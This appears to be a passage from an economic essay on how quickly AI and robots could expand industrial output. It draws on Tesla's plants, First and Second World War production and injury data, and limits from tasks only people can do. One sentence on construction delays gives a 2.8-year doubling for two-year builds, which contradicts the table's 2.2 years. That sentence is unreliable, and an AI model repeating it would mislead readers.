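Tesla built similar cars in Shanghai and near Berlin, so comparing the two plants shows how much location matters. Shanghai officials approved the project in stages so work could start early. Near Berlin, Tesla built under provisional permits and had largely finished the plant by autumn 2021, but it didn't receive final approval until March 2022. Permits may explain about half of the ten-month difference between the two plants.

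Equipping a factory can take longer than constructing the building, as it did at the Army's shell plant in Mesquite, Texas. TSMC delayed its Arizona plant partly because it lacked workers skilled enough to install the equipment. Capable robots could do that work and build through the night, and AI could prepare permit applications, but neither could shorten a public consultation whose length is set by law.

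Binder doubts that regulation could stop the expansion. If one American state banned the robots, companies could build in another, and if the United States held back, China might go ahead. This is a good reason to expect construction somewhere, but building quickly would also require electricity, ports and suppliers in the places that allow it.

Slow construction does more than postpone the first new factories, because each generation of plants has to wait for the one before. Suppose that industry could expand by a rate g each year if construction were instant, but new plants take L years to build. The growth rate r then satisfies

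r = g × e^(−rL)

With g at 0.6, the figure used earlier for Binder's simple model, the results are:

| Construction time | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 2.2 years |
| 3.5 years | 2.8 years |

If construction took two years, doubling all output would take nearly twice as long, at 2.8 years, until builders became faster. Growth would still be much faster than any large economy has managed.

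### Guaranteed buyers and wartime accidents

A new factory may lose its customers before it pays for itself. According to Cancian and colleagues, American plants had finished only 64 tanks by the World War I armistice, but they kept building under their wartime contracts and had made 799 by the end of March 1919. Private investors would hesitate to build factories that might deliver most of their output after the demand had ended, unless their sales were guaranteed.

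Binder expects robots to be so profitable that investors would not need guaranteed purchases. He also thinks countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. Rivalry between states could well lead governments to guarantee purchases, as they did in wartime. But voters who feel no military threat may not accept years of restricted consumption, and weaker investment would slow growth while it lasted.

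Wartime governments also accepted defects, including fractured hulls, and many injuries to workers. *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944* (Kossoris, 1945) estimates that disabling work injuries rose from 1.38 million in 1938 to 2.41 million in 1943. *Work Injuries in the United States During 1943* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1944) reports that 18,400 people died from work injuries in 1943. These totals cover all kinds of work, including farming. Manufacturing accounted for 2,900 of the 15,900 deaths in 1944. *Fatal Work Injuries in Shipyards, 1943 and 1944* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1945) reports that about 700 private shipyard workers died over those two years and another 173,000 suffered disabling injuries.

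American manufacturing had 383 workplace deaths in 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A look at workplace deaths and nonfatal injuries and illnesses*. The death rate per worker was about five times higher in 1944.

Accepting this danger probably didn't make production much faster. The working time lost to injuries in 1944 equalled that of 145,000 full-time employees, close to the number of workers the most urgent programmes lacked. Shipyards cut their injury rate by a quarter that year, which Kossoris credits largely to a government safety campaign. The injury rate in explosives plants was less than a third of the manufacturing average. Modern safety standards therefore probably wouldn't slow an expansion much, especially if robots did the most dangerous work.

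### The industrial base in 1940 and today

| United States | 1940 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | About 10 million, nearly a third of non-farm jobs | About 12.6 million, 8% of non-farm jobs |
| Machine-tool output | $450 million, about 0.4% of GDP | Roughly $7 billion, about 0.02% of GDP |
| Unemployment | About 14% | About 4% |

The United States has fewer idle workers than it did in 1940, and its machine-tool industry is far smaller relative to the economy. American factories use about three-quarters of their capacity, but some slack is normal, and no official figure for 1940 is directly comparable.

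Supply chains have also spread abroad. According to Hot Air's *The Two-Front Illusion*, plants in one region could cast, machine and assemble a Sherman tank's engine block in the 1940s, while a modern missile's guidance system might need parts from Japan and France and software from Taiwan. The American government can't order foreign suppliers to give it priority.

AI could find spare capacity among thousands of companies only if it had the data. According to *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition*, many small manufacturers have not connected their systems to the internet, and nobody knows exactly how many companies make up the defence industry. The article also describes a failed attempt in 1942 to track 36 materials across the war economy. The paperwork overwhelmed contractors and officials, and the armed services ignored the limits they were given. Even if AI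 had done the paperwork, the services could still have ignored the limits.

The same article puts China's shipbuilding capacity at 232 times that of the United States. This gap may matter less than it seems, since American yards had built almost no ocean-going freighters for fifteen years before the wartime programme. But the United States had the world's largest steel and machinery industries at the time to supply its new yards.

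In 1940, the United States had both the most advanced industry and millions of people looking for work. Today, China is probably better placed than the United States to start building robots and power plants. It makes about half of the world's steel, around a third of its machine tools and most of its batteries, and it has idle steelworks and solar factories. *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* cites a projection that China will have 45% of world manufacturing by 2030 and the United States 11%. But China is weaker in advanced chips, and export controls limit what it can buy.

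A large industrial base matters mainly at the start. If output doubled every year in both countries, a fourfold lead would equal two years of growth, so the smaller country could cancel it out by starting two years earlier.

### What if some tasks still need people?

Many economists expect slower gains because new technologies take time to spread and some work is hard to automate. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power did little for British productivity until after 1830, because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy. He also cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus suggesting that most conditions for runaway growth are far from being met. Much of the economy is physical and personal work that is hard to automate, such as cutting hair and looking after small children.

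Binder replies that an industrial expansion needs construction, machining and assembly, not services such as hairdressing. That answer works well for forecasting physical output, but less well for forecasting GDP, which includes those services. He also dismisses delays in adopting AI as small compared with the uncertainty over when it will become capable enough. But those delays would still affect how quickly production grows after that point.

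The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. He assumes that AI will profitably take over about 5% of work and cut the cost of that work by about 14%, which raises productivity by 0.7%. Extra investment accounts for the rest of the 1%. Binder objects that this in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly all physical work.

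Suppose instead that AI and robots do 95% of the work at a company with 1,000 employees. The remaining tasks currently occupy 50 people, and the other 950 are free to help with them. If machines are plentiful, output depends on how many people do those tasks.

| Share of freed workers who move | People on remaining tasks | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 times |
| 10% | 145 | 2.9 times |
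| 50% | 525 | 10.5 times |
| All | 1,000 | 20 times |

The last row matches Binder's twentyfold figure. In the first years, output might be much closer to the top rows, because people need time to learn new jobs and some won't want to move.

Twentyfold growth takes 4.3 doublings. If the first doubling took about four and a half years and later ones 1.2 years each, as in Binder's simple model, output would reach that limit after eight or nine years. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If it had not, the limit would be permanent, and output could grow only as fast as the workforce or its productivity in those tasks.

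How much this limit matters depends on the share of tasks that machines can't do. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A twentyfold increase might be enough. But if people still had to do one task in five, output could grow only fivefold.
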